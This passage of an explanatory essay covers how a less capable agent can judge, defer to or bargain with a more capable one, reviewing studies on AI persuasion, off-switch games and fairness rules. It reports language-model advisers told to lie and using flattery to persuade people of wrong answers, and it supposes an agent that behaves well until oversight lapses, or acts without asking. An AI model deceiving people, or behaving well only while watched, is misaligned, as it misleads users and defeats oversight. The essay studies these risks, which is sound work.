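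Kraus and colleagues note that an appeal to self-interest has no effect on an agent that already sees everything that follows from its beliefs. Ben is in that position with the original payoffs, so Ada can't honestly appeal to his self-interest and would have to offer him something.

Agents on the same team can argue more briefly, because they know how their jobs fit together. In a simulation of combat helicopters, a commander announces that the team has finished assigning firing positions, but one pilot has never received one. The pilot's program infers that the commander must believe this pilot has a position, because the assignment is finished only if every pilot has one. It reports only that it has no position, since the commander already accepts the rest of the reasoning. The commander accepts the correction because the program treats each agent as the expert on its own part of the job.

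The program also checks whether an argument is worth having. For example, two defenders in a simulated football match may disagree about whether the ball threatens their goal, and the other team could score while they argue.

Ben could use the same method on Ada's reasoning. He doesn't have to follow all of it to notice a mistake in the part about his money.

### Persuasion without explanation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what another agent believes or does, and explanation is one form of it. To test whether a persuader succeeds by explaining, one can measure how well it persuades others of false claims.

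In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them by text with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Its assigned answers to the first four questions discussed were all correct, half correct or all wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

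The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on that fifth question.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Participants learned the right answers as they went | Adviser right on the first four | Right on half | Wrong on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (123 people) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
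| 3 (203 people in conversations) | One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants who didn't learn the right answers trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Learning the answers helped a great deal, mostly by sharply reducing trust in bad advisers, as trust in good advisers was already high.

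In the first experiment, participants' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. They noticed when an adviser was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. Ben would have the same trouble working out whether to doubt Ada's competence or her willingness.

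Across all four experiments, language models persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71% of the time, counting only the conversations where the adviser's record couldn't explain the difference. Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who began 50% confident and 17 points among people who began 90% confident. The advantage came mainly from people who were confident in the right answer and didn't change their minds. So conversation helps people recognise a bad argument, provided they already know something about the subject.

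The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers given the same instructions. The model persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. On the last question, the humans succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The model succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that was only marginally significant. The model therefore seems to have been better at making a false answer sound right, although the experiment was too small to show that having a true answer helped the model and the humans by different amounts.

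Jones and colleagues also found that flattery in a model's opening message was associated with a higher chance of success, even after they controlled for how the participant had begun the conversation. This is only a correlation, but flattery gives no reason to think an answer is correct.

These were short conversations about puzzles that the researchers had picked for their difficulty, and most of the participants were students with nothing at stake. People may take more care with their own money. The difficulty of the puzzles does fit Ben's situation, since he most needs Ada's explanation where he knows least.

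*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human competition in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Ordinary people shifted these ratings by 4.7 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. By the same measure, winners of a persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the proposals and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

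Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. They moved people by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did. The gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. AI also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

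These experiments suggest that the AI won by supplying more information than a person could, not by arguing better sentence for sentence. They don't show that it misled anyone, because most policy questions have no established correct answer. Someone in Ben's position can't check 294 words of claims in the time it takes to read them. He may be unable to tell a good reason from one that is merely convincing, and the more capable Ada is, the more convincing reasons she can produce for either plan. He can reasonably ask her for her three best reasons in 50 words each, which would remove her advantage in volume, though the reasons could still be false.

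### Checking a reason instead of finding it

Ben can judge Ada's plans without being as good at planning as she is, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. If Ada searches thousands of possible schedules for one that meets every deadline within Ben's budget, he only has to go down the list of deadlines and add up the costs to check it, so he can benefit from her skill without having to trust it.

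Explaining one's reasons works best for claims that something exists or is possible. Ben can check that Ada's schedule works more easily than he can check that no better one exists, since the second check could require repeating her search. But he and Ada disagree about whether plan A is better than plan B. To check that, he has to know how well plan B could have gone with a planner as able as the one behind plan A.

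Some statements are also hard to check one at a time. Two researchers in Jones and colleagues' study independently labelled the conversations. They agreed reasonably well on most features but poorly on which statements were misleading without being false, even though they had the correct answers, which Ben wouldn't have.

A second capable agent might help by pointing out the flaws in Ada's case. Debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, has two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. Nayebi notes that its guarantees depend on the judge being correct and unbiased. If Ben can't recognise a sound objection, a second expert leaves him with two well-made cases and no reliable way to choose between them.

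He can also check a sample of the claims in Ada's explanation. If five of the 20 claims are false and he checks five at random, he has an 81% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one is false, his chance falls to 25%, and the whole plan may depend on that claim. He would do better to ask Ada first which claims would change her mind if they were false, and to check those.

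## Deciding whether to follow the more capable agent

When Ben can't check Ada's reasons, he still has to decide whether to act on her conclusion. *Deference* means acting on another agent's judgement without checking the reasons for it. People often defer to doctors and mechanics, and they usually benefit. Whether Ben should defer to Ada depends on how often she is right and how likely she is to tell him what she really thinks.

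### How much trust deference needs

In the version where both agents want the better plan, suppose Ben can earmark his money for either plan, so the choice is his. He thinks plan A has a 0.3 probability of being better. He knows Ada's judgement is right 90% of the time, whichever plan is better, but he suspects she has a private reason to favour plan A. She reports her judgement honestly with probability *t*, and otherwise says "A" whatever she thinks.

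Suppose Ada says "A". If A is the better plan, the probability of her saying so is 0.9*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 − 0.1*t*. If B is better, it is 0.1*t* + (1 − *t*), or 1 − 0.9*t*. Bayes' rule turns Ben's odds of 3 to 7 into

3(1 − 0.1*t*) to 7(1 − 0.9*t*).

If *t* is below 2/3, the first number is smaller than the second, so Ben should ignore her and fund plan B. At *t* = 1/2, for example, he would get the better plan 60% of the time by following her recommendations and average 6.6 points, compared with 7.2 if he funded plan B without listening to her.

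If Ada were never wrong, *t* would still have to be at least 4/7. In general, when Ben starts with a probability *p* below one half and Ada is right with probability *r*, he needs

*t* ≥ (1 − 2*p*)/(*r* − *p*),

and if *r* is below 1 − *p*, no amount of honesty is enough.

| Ada is right | Trust needed if Ben starts at 0.4 | If he starts at 0.3 | If he starts at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of the time | 0.67 | 1 | Never enough |
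| 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 | Never enough |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

If Ben's trust in Ada is below a certain level, her ability can't make up for it, because her skill affects what she says only when she is honest. When she is dishonest, she says "A" however well she forecasts. Her word counts for much more when it goes against her suspected interest. If she says "B", Ben can believe her at any value of *t* above zero, since she would never say "B" dishonestly.

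Ben can also check some of the evidence himself, which may reduce how much he needs to trust her before he defers. If the evidence raises his own estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, the trust he needs in a 90% forecaster drops from 0.67 to 0.40. Her record can help him estimate *t*.

This changes if he can't earmark the money and must either hand it over or keep it. He should then pay regardless of what he thinks of her advice, because even he estimates that plan A is better than no deal. He would be going along with her without believing her, which an observer couldn't tell from the payment alone.

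### How well people judge when to follow

Ben calculated as if he knew Ada's accuracy and honesty, but people usually have to estimate these while they work. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer.

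The players seldom overruled the machines. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, and following them mostly paid off:

| Who answered | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| Human players, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI teammate on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

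Players dropped a correct first answer for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. When their first answer was wrong, they failed to adopt an AI teammate's correct answer 3.9% of the time, but this rose to 64.5% when the other AI teammate agreed with their mistake. Such cases must have been rare, or the overall rate couldn't be so low. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, players who had been right switched to it more than 10% of the time. Players relied most on agreement when they revised an answer, and it was usually a good signal. The confidence scores were nearly useless for choosing between answers because different agents used the scale so differently. Players who followed the scores were right 52.3% of the time.

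On the other type of question, any player could interrupt to answer, but a wrong interruption lost the team points and its chance at the question. The human players had to decide in advance whether to let an AI teammate interrupt or to mute it. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI teammate interrupted with "Willy Wonka", 90% confident. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the AI. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of mutings came later than they should have, often after the AI had already lost the team points.

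A teammate muted on one type of question still offered answers on the other. Similarly, Ben can listen to Ada's advice while keeping control of the money.

Gor and colleagues found far less misplaced trust than Jones and colleagues did with their deceptive adviser. But the players in Gor's study knew their subject, and the AI agents were trying to help. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the question writers aimed for questions on which people and machines had different strengths. The results are more informative about partners who complement each other than about following a partner who is better at nearly everything.

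### Insisting, giving way or guiding

Ada also has to decide whether to insist on plan A, give way to Ben, or start towards plan A and see whether he changes his mind. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) tested a robot arm programmed to take the third approach. Fifty-one people used a joystick to steer the arm towards two bottles on a table. Each person chose which bottle the arm should pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice, to imitate a case where the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

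The robot's model of a person is based on one number, *adaptability*, which is the probability that the person switches to the robot's goal after seeing the robot pursue it. Adaptability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at once. The robot started with uncertain estimates of this number and of which bottle the person wanted, and it revised both after each joystick movement. If someone kept pushing left while the arm moved right, the robot lowered its estimate of that person's adaptability.

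In the robot's calculations, the better bottle was worth 11 points, the other bottle 10, and each step of disagreement cost 0.32. So it was worth pressing on only if the disagreement was likely to end within about three steps. Someone with an adaptability of 0.5 takes two steps on average to come round, which costs 0.64 points for a gain of 1. At 0.25 it takes four steps and costs 1.28, and the robot should give way. (The full calculation also discounts later steps and allows for how clearly the person can tell where the arm is heading.)

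Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with two simpler ones.

| What the robot did | Which bottle it reached | People's trust in the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always went for the better bottle | The better one every time | Lowest |
| Guided people who seemed adaptable and gave way to the rest | The better one for 9 of 16 people in the last of three trials | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Always followed the person | The person's own choice in all three trials for 15 of 17 people | Highest, but not significantly above the guiding robot's |

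Guiding therefore achieved some of the performance gain that insisting would have brought, with no obvious loss of trust. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The researchers told people in the second and third groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report telling the first group this, so some of that group's distrust may have been surprise.

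The penalty for disagreement in this model represents lost trust. The researchers had to add it explicitly because only the arm could move the bottles, so a robot designed only to complete the task would have ignored the joystick. When two partners carry a table, neither can ignore the other, because the table stops moving if they pull in opposite directions. Ben controls the money, so he is like someone carrying the other end of the table, and Ada has to take his objections into account even if she doesn't care about his trust.

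*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results for carrying a table and for passing a person walking the other way. It also describes a useful first step, in which the arm moves straight ahead, towards both bottles, to test how the person responds with the joystick. Ada could likewise begin with work that both plans need and find out how firmly Ben holds his view before she opposes it.

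### Earning trust and then spending it

These experiments treat a person's adaptability as fixed for the length of the task. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) considers a longer series of tasks, in which the robot's behaviour changes how much its supervisor trusts it. The more she trusts it, the less often she watches. On each task, the robot can follow the plan she expects, which is less efficient, or its own most efficient plan, which may look wrong to her because her map of the building is out of date.

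In the model, the human's trust in the robot rises by one level when the robot follows the plan she expects. A surprising plan usually lowers her trust if she is watching, but it raises her trust if she isn't, because she then learns only that the robot did the job. With four levels of trust, the robot usually did best by following the expected plan at the lower two levels and its own plan at the upper two.

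People then supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds, in which they could either watch it or label images for extra points. By the last round, their trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot used this policy, compared with 0.55 when it chose between the two plans at random and 0.39 when it always took its own best plan. Trust grew fastest when the robot always did what people expected, but the total cost of its plans was much higher. The size of that increase depended heavily on the researchers' settings, which gave some moves through rubble up to 245 times the cost of an ordinary step.

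Under trust-aware planning, Ada should insist on a surprising plan only once Ben has reason to trust her. Until then, she should do what he expects or explain herself. This is sensible if she is right and they want the same thing. But with the original payoffs, an Ada who meant to run plan A could behave well until Ben stopped checking, and her record up to that point would look the same to him as a well-meaning Ada's. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, and suggest that a robot unsure of its model should avoid building complete trust. Ben might reasonably keep checking occasionally, however well things have gone.

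### Taking advantage of a partner that gives way

If Ada is a machine and Ben is a person, giving way carries another risk. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play games for money with another person or an AI agent. In one game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and none for her partner. Like Ben when he hands over his money, the first player gains by letting the second decide only if she doesn't take advantage.

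People expected AI agents to cooperate about as much as humans. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to take the risk of cooperating, and 83% expected an AI agent to. But once the partner had done so, 75% cooperated in return with a human and only 34% with an AI agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI agent.

People seem to have exploited the machines for the money rather than for the pleasure of beating them. Karpus and colleagues tested whether pleasure was the motive with a game in which a player who betrayed a cooperative partner would score more than the partner but less than by cooperating. Cooperation rates were 86% with humans and 80% with AI agents, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants also reported feeling guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI agents.

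The result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan, using the same instructions in translation. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with humans and machines and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that they would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than Americans did. These games were run in 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so neither result is a safe guide to how people treat AI agents now.

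Whether people cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 people in which agents built on language models took on a selfish, cooperative or fair character. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that people in mixed groups also respond more to what their partners do than to whether those partners are human.

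So Ada shouldn't count on Ben's gratitude. If plan B requires her to do costly work before Ben pays, she bears the risk, and his confidence that she will do the work doesn't show that he will pay. She can still give way, but she would be safer working in stages and asking for part of the money at each stage.

### Dividing the decisions

One agent needn't decide everything. Van den Steen studied who should control which decisions when people openly disagree, and concluded that complementary decisions should go to one person, while decisions that can substitute for each other should go to different people.

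Suppose the shared plan involves two decisions. Ada and Ben favour different options on each, and each thinks their own option has a 0.8 chance of being right and the other's a 0.2 chance. If the decisions are complements, like the span of a bridge and its supports, the plan works only if both are right. If they are substitutes, like two places to search for a missing hiker, one right decision is enough.

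| Who decides | Whose estimate | Chance of success if both must be right | Chance if one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent decides both | The agent in charge | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| One agent decides both | The other agent | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Each decides one | Both agents | 0.16 | 0.84 |

With complements, each agent expects the other to ruin a divided plan. Both would rather toss a coin for control of the whole plan, which gives each an expected chance of success of 0.34, the average of 0.64 and 0.04. With substitutes, the coin toss gives each an expected chance of 0.66, and both would rather take one decision each. In both cases, they can agree on an arrangement without settling who is right. An agent with more to gain from success could also pay the other for control instead of tossing a coin.

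### When each knows something the other doesn't

Even after Ben puts Ada in charge of a decision, he may want her to ask before she acts. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game*, which models this choice for an AI assistant and a user who share the same payoff. The assistant can act, do nothing, or ask the user for permission. If the user is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by always asking.

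Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), let each side know something the other doesn't. In their main example, an assistant has written some code to delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

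| | Older code | Newer code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects an average of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The overall average is 1.

The assistant and the user do better if the assistant runs older code without asking, which averages +1, and asks only about newer code. The user then knows that any question is about newer code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Asking now averages 2.5, and the overall average rises to 1.75. Even though both sides are rational and want the same thing, the assistant skips some questions because the user would learn nothing about the code's age if it always asked.

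Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is still optimal if the assistant has no relevant information beyond what the user knows. If the user knows nothing beyond what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to ask. Between these extremes, the assistant should sometimes ask less often when the user is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always ask if the user can see only the first digit. If she can see the full number, it should run one of its two programs without asking. She then knows that any question is about the other program, and can use the full version number to answer it better.

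Talking can also change who defers. If the assistant in the first example could tell the user which type of code it had written, she could make every decision and they would average 2 points, the most possible. They would also average 2 if she instead told the assistant her version number and let it make every decision.

Garber and colleagues show that when messages are too short to convey everything, giving the assistant more messages to choose from can make it ask less often. A new message lets the pair act in a combination of cases that they couldn't single out before, and reaching the best combination may take more questions or fewer.

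So Ben can't rely on more information or more conversation to make Ada consult him. If he wants a say in every case, he has to require it and accept a lower payoff, by an average of 0.75 points in the file example. He may have good reason to do this. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff an assistant pursues may leave out some of what its user wants, and a user can't correct a decision they never hear about.

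These results also assume that the two sides share a payoff and that asking questions doesn't reduce it. Under the original payoffs, if Ada already held Ben's money, she would run plan A without asking him, whatever either of them knew, because his honest answer would be "B".

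## Working out a compromise

Ben already knows that plan A gives him only 3, so better advice won't make him want it. He and Ada need an arrangement that neither would have picked alone. They might not keep to it, but that is a separate problem, so we assume for now that any agreement they make is binding.

### Forms of compromise

Ada and Ben could combine parts of both plans. Suppose plans A and B differ only in site and timetable. Switching from B's site to A's makes the plan worth 5 points more to Ada and 1 point less to Ben, while switching from B's timetable to A's makes it worth 1 point more to Ada and 5 less to Ben. A plan with A's site and B's timetable is then worth 8 points to each of them, one less than their favourite plan, because each gives way on the point that matters less to them.

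Many plans can't be split into parts so easily. Ada and Ben could then carry out one plan, and one of them could make a side payment to the other. If points transfer one for one, plan B with a payment of 1.5 from Ben gives Ada 4.5 and Ben 7.5. If one plan were worth more in total, they could choose it and use the payment to divide the total between them.

If the choice comes up repeatedly, they can take turns. Running plan A once in every four rounds also averages 4.5 and 7.5 if they value all rounds equally. But with a discount factor of 0.8, Ada's weighted average over four rounds is 5.0 if plan A comes first and 4.0 if it comes last.

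A lottery achieves the same result when a choice comes up only once. If plan A is chosen with probability *p*, Ada gets 3 + 6*p* on average and Ben gets 9 − 6*p*. Ben has to accept the result even if he loses and would rather have kept his money.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that in some borderline cases both agents prefer a compromise that meets only part of their goals, even though a deal that met all of them would also be worth making.

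### Dividing the gains

Ben gains from any lottery in which the chance of plan A is below five in six, and Ada gains from all of them, so they can still disagree over a wide range of lotteries.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains compared with no deal. For Ada and Ben, the product is (2 + 6*p*)(5 − 6*p*). The two gains add up to 7, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each should gain 3.5. This happens when *p* is one in four, giving Ada a total of 4.5 and Ben 7.5.

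Nash derived the product from four conditions, and proved that no other rule meets them all:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry*: agents in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- *Independence of units*: doubling all of Ben's numbers, including his no-deal payoff, doesn't change the lottery. Nobody can say how one of his points compares with one of Ada's.
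- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list Nash's rule alongside three others. With the original payoffs, the four rules give these results:

| Rule | How it picks a deal | Ada | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
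| Nash | Largest product of gains | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each could gain | 5.08 | 6.92 |
| Egalitarian | Largest gain for whoever gains less | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Utilitarian | Largest total | Any lottery | Any lottery |

The utilitarian rule can't choose between the lotteries here, because they all total 12. Both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules also depend on the units. If all of Ben's numbers doubled, the utilitarian rule would choose plan B for certain, and the egalitarian rule would raise the chance of plan A from 25% to 44%.

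The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the most each agent could get without pushing the other below no deal. Ada could get 8, a gain of 7, and Ben could get 9, a gain of 5. The rule keeps their actual gains in the same ratio of 7 to 5, so it chooses plan A about 35% of the time. (Stastny and colleagues' formula uses each agent's best payoff even if the other would refuse it. That version gives Ada 5.31 and Ben 6.69.)

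The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not satisfy Nash's fourth condition. Suppose a law forbade lotteries with more than a 50% chance of plan A. Neither rule would have chosen any of those lotteries, so Nash's answer stays the same. But the most Ada could get falls from 8 to 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives her 4.5 instead of 5.08.

In exchange, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies a condition called monotonicity. If a change lets Ben get at least as much as before for every payoff to Ada, and the most she could get stays the same, he shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can break this condition. Suppose plan A changed to give Ada 8 and Ben 5. The most each could get would still be 8 and 9, and Ben could get more than before for any payoff to Ada above 3. Yet Nash's rule would lower his payoff from 7.5 to 7.3, because each point he gave up would now bring Ada 1.25 points. The Kalai–Smorodinsky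 rule would raise his payoff from 6.92 to 7.11.

Neither condition is obviously right. Ada can argue that her better prospects should affect the compromise, and Ben can reply that outcomes nobody was going to choose are irrelevant.

The no-deal payoffs usually matter more than the choice between these two rules. Suppose Ada finds a way to do better without Ben, and they use Nash's rule:

| Ada's no-deal payoff | Points left to share | Chance of plan A | Ada gets | Ben gets |
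| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 25% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 58% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 75% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 83% | 8 | 4 |

Each extra point in her no-deal payoff, which is what she could get alone, moves half a point from Ben to her, until the payoff reaches 8 and there is nothing left to share. Once her no-deal payoff is at least 3, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answers as Nash's, because the most either agent could gain is then the whole surplus.

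Ada therefore has a reason to exaggerate her no-deal payoff. If a mediator used Nash's rule and believed her, claiming 5 instead of 1 would earn her 2 extra points. If she claimed 7 and Ben claimed 6, the mediator would wrongly conclude that no deal could help them both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study a similar problem, in which the deal depends on how much agents say their goals are worth to them. They find that a strict set of rules is more stable but less efficient than a tolerant one.

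### When agents have different ideas of fairness

If Ada insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Ben on Nash's, they disagree about 0.58 of a point. If they fail to agree, Ada would lose at least 3.5 points and Ben at least 2.9. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of dispute *normative disagreement*, meaning that the two sides disagree about which principle to use when choosing among deals that would benefit them both.

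This problem arises when several reasonable rules lead to different outcomes. It doesn't arise in symmetric cases. If Ada and Ben both had a no-deal payoff of 4, a fair coin toss would satisfy every rule in the table. Impartial rules can also exclude some proposals in lopsided cases. If the choice were between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer the second option, but no impartial rule would select it because it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player.

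Stastny and colleagues tested how much differing ideas of fairness harm cooperation by training simple learning programs separately and then pairing them. In one lopsided game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same concert, but each prefers a different composer. One concert gives the higher total, and the other is better for the worse-off player. Separately trained programs usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. In the lopsided games, separately trained programs with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than programs trained together, and those with different ideas did much worse. In a coin-collecting game, some programs wrongly treated a partner's different idea of fairness as cheating and punished it.

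Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a *norm-adaptive* program, which starts with one rule from a list of fairness rules it can accept. If its partner's behaviour fits another rule on the list, it picks again. It punishes only behaviour that fits no rule on the list. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two programs' lists had no rule in common.

However, a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible one. If Ada accepts either rule and Ben accepts only Nash's, they will use Nash's, and she will get 4.5 instead of 5.08. If Ben would give in with probability *q*, insisting is worth 5.08*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to Ada and giving way is worth 4.5, so she should insist only if *q* is above 86%. For Ben, the threshold is 83%. Over a gap this small, flexibility makes sense for both, though an agent known for it may lose the 0.58 every time.

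These programs had exact information about each other's payoffs, and the researchers wrote the lists of rules by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might first discuss and agree on the conditions behind each rule. Ada and Ben could do this before they knew their payoffs, when neither could tell which rule would favour them.

### Compromise between different beliefs

Agents that disagree about facts can sometimes find a compromise that both expect to be better than any lottery. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. Critch found that if their beliefs differ, the weights have to change over time.

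*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If their robot cuts it in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't match this, because a colour that neither person cares about gives it no reason to favour one of them.

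In general, the machine should choose the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities each party assigned in advance to what the machine has since observed, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the payoffs each party expects from the action, given its own beliefs. If the parties hold the same beliefs, *P*₁ always equals *P*₂, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

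Suppose Ada and Ben have the original payoffs and equal starting weights. Ada thinks there is a 0.8 chance that prices will rise before they spend the money, and Ben thinks 0.4. If prices rise, the weights become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1 in Ada's favour. Plan A then scores 2 × 9 + 3 = 21 and plan B scores 2 × 3 + 9 = 15, so they carry out plan A. If prices don't rise, the weights become 0.2 to 0.6, or 1 to 3, and they carry out plan B because it scores 30 and plan A scores 18. Ada expects 7.8 from this arrangement and Ben expects 6.6, while a fair coin toss between the plans would give each an expected payoff of 6.

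They can also improve on Nash's lottery by tossing a fair coin to choose between the plans if prices rise, and carrying out plan B otherwise. Ada then expects 5.4 instead of 4.5, and Ben expects 7.8 instead of 7.5.

The shift gives more weight to Ada's interests, but the machine does not defer to her opinions. It still uses Ben's own beliefs to judge what is good for Ben.

But Ada and Ben can't both get the averages they expect, 5.4 and 7.8, because each plan still totals 12 points. If the true chance of a price rise were 0.6, the second arrangement would average 4.8 for Ada and 7.2 for Ben, who would have done better with the plain lottery. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Critch presented the result as a description of efficient policies, not a recommendation, and said the dynamics it describes could have many bad outcomes. He values efficiency because an efficient joint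 plan is more likely to leave both sides better off than no deal.

The result also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own, which is a large assumption when one party is more capable. If Ada is usually the better forecaster, her willingness to bet should make Ben wonder whether he is wrong, and the closer he moves to her view, the less they both expect to gain from the bet. If he doesn't change his view, a long agreement could give his interests less and less weight. After three independent observations like the price rise, the weights would be 8 to 1 in Ada's favor.

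### What a stronger negotiator gains in practice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents of unequal capability bargain over real goods. Sixty-nine employees told Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a $100 budget. Claude agents then haggled for them, without consulting them, in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the deals in one all-Opus market counted. There were 186 of them, worth just over $4,000 in total.

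Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so these differences are sizeable. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. So someone in Ben's position can't rely on his sense of fairness to detect that Ada has out-negotiated him. He would learn more by comparing prices across several similar deals.

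Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on their prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, so the gap between models might differ among strangers with more at stake.

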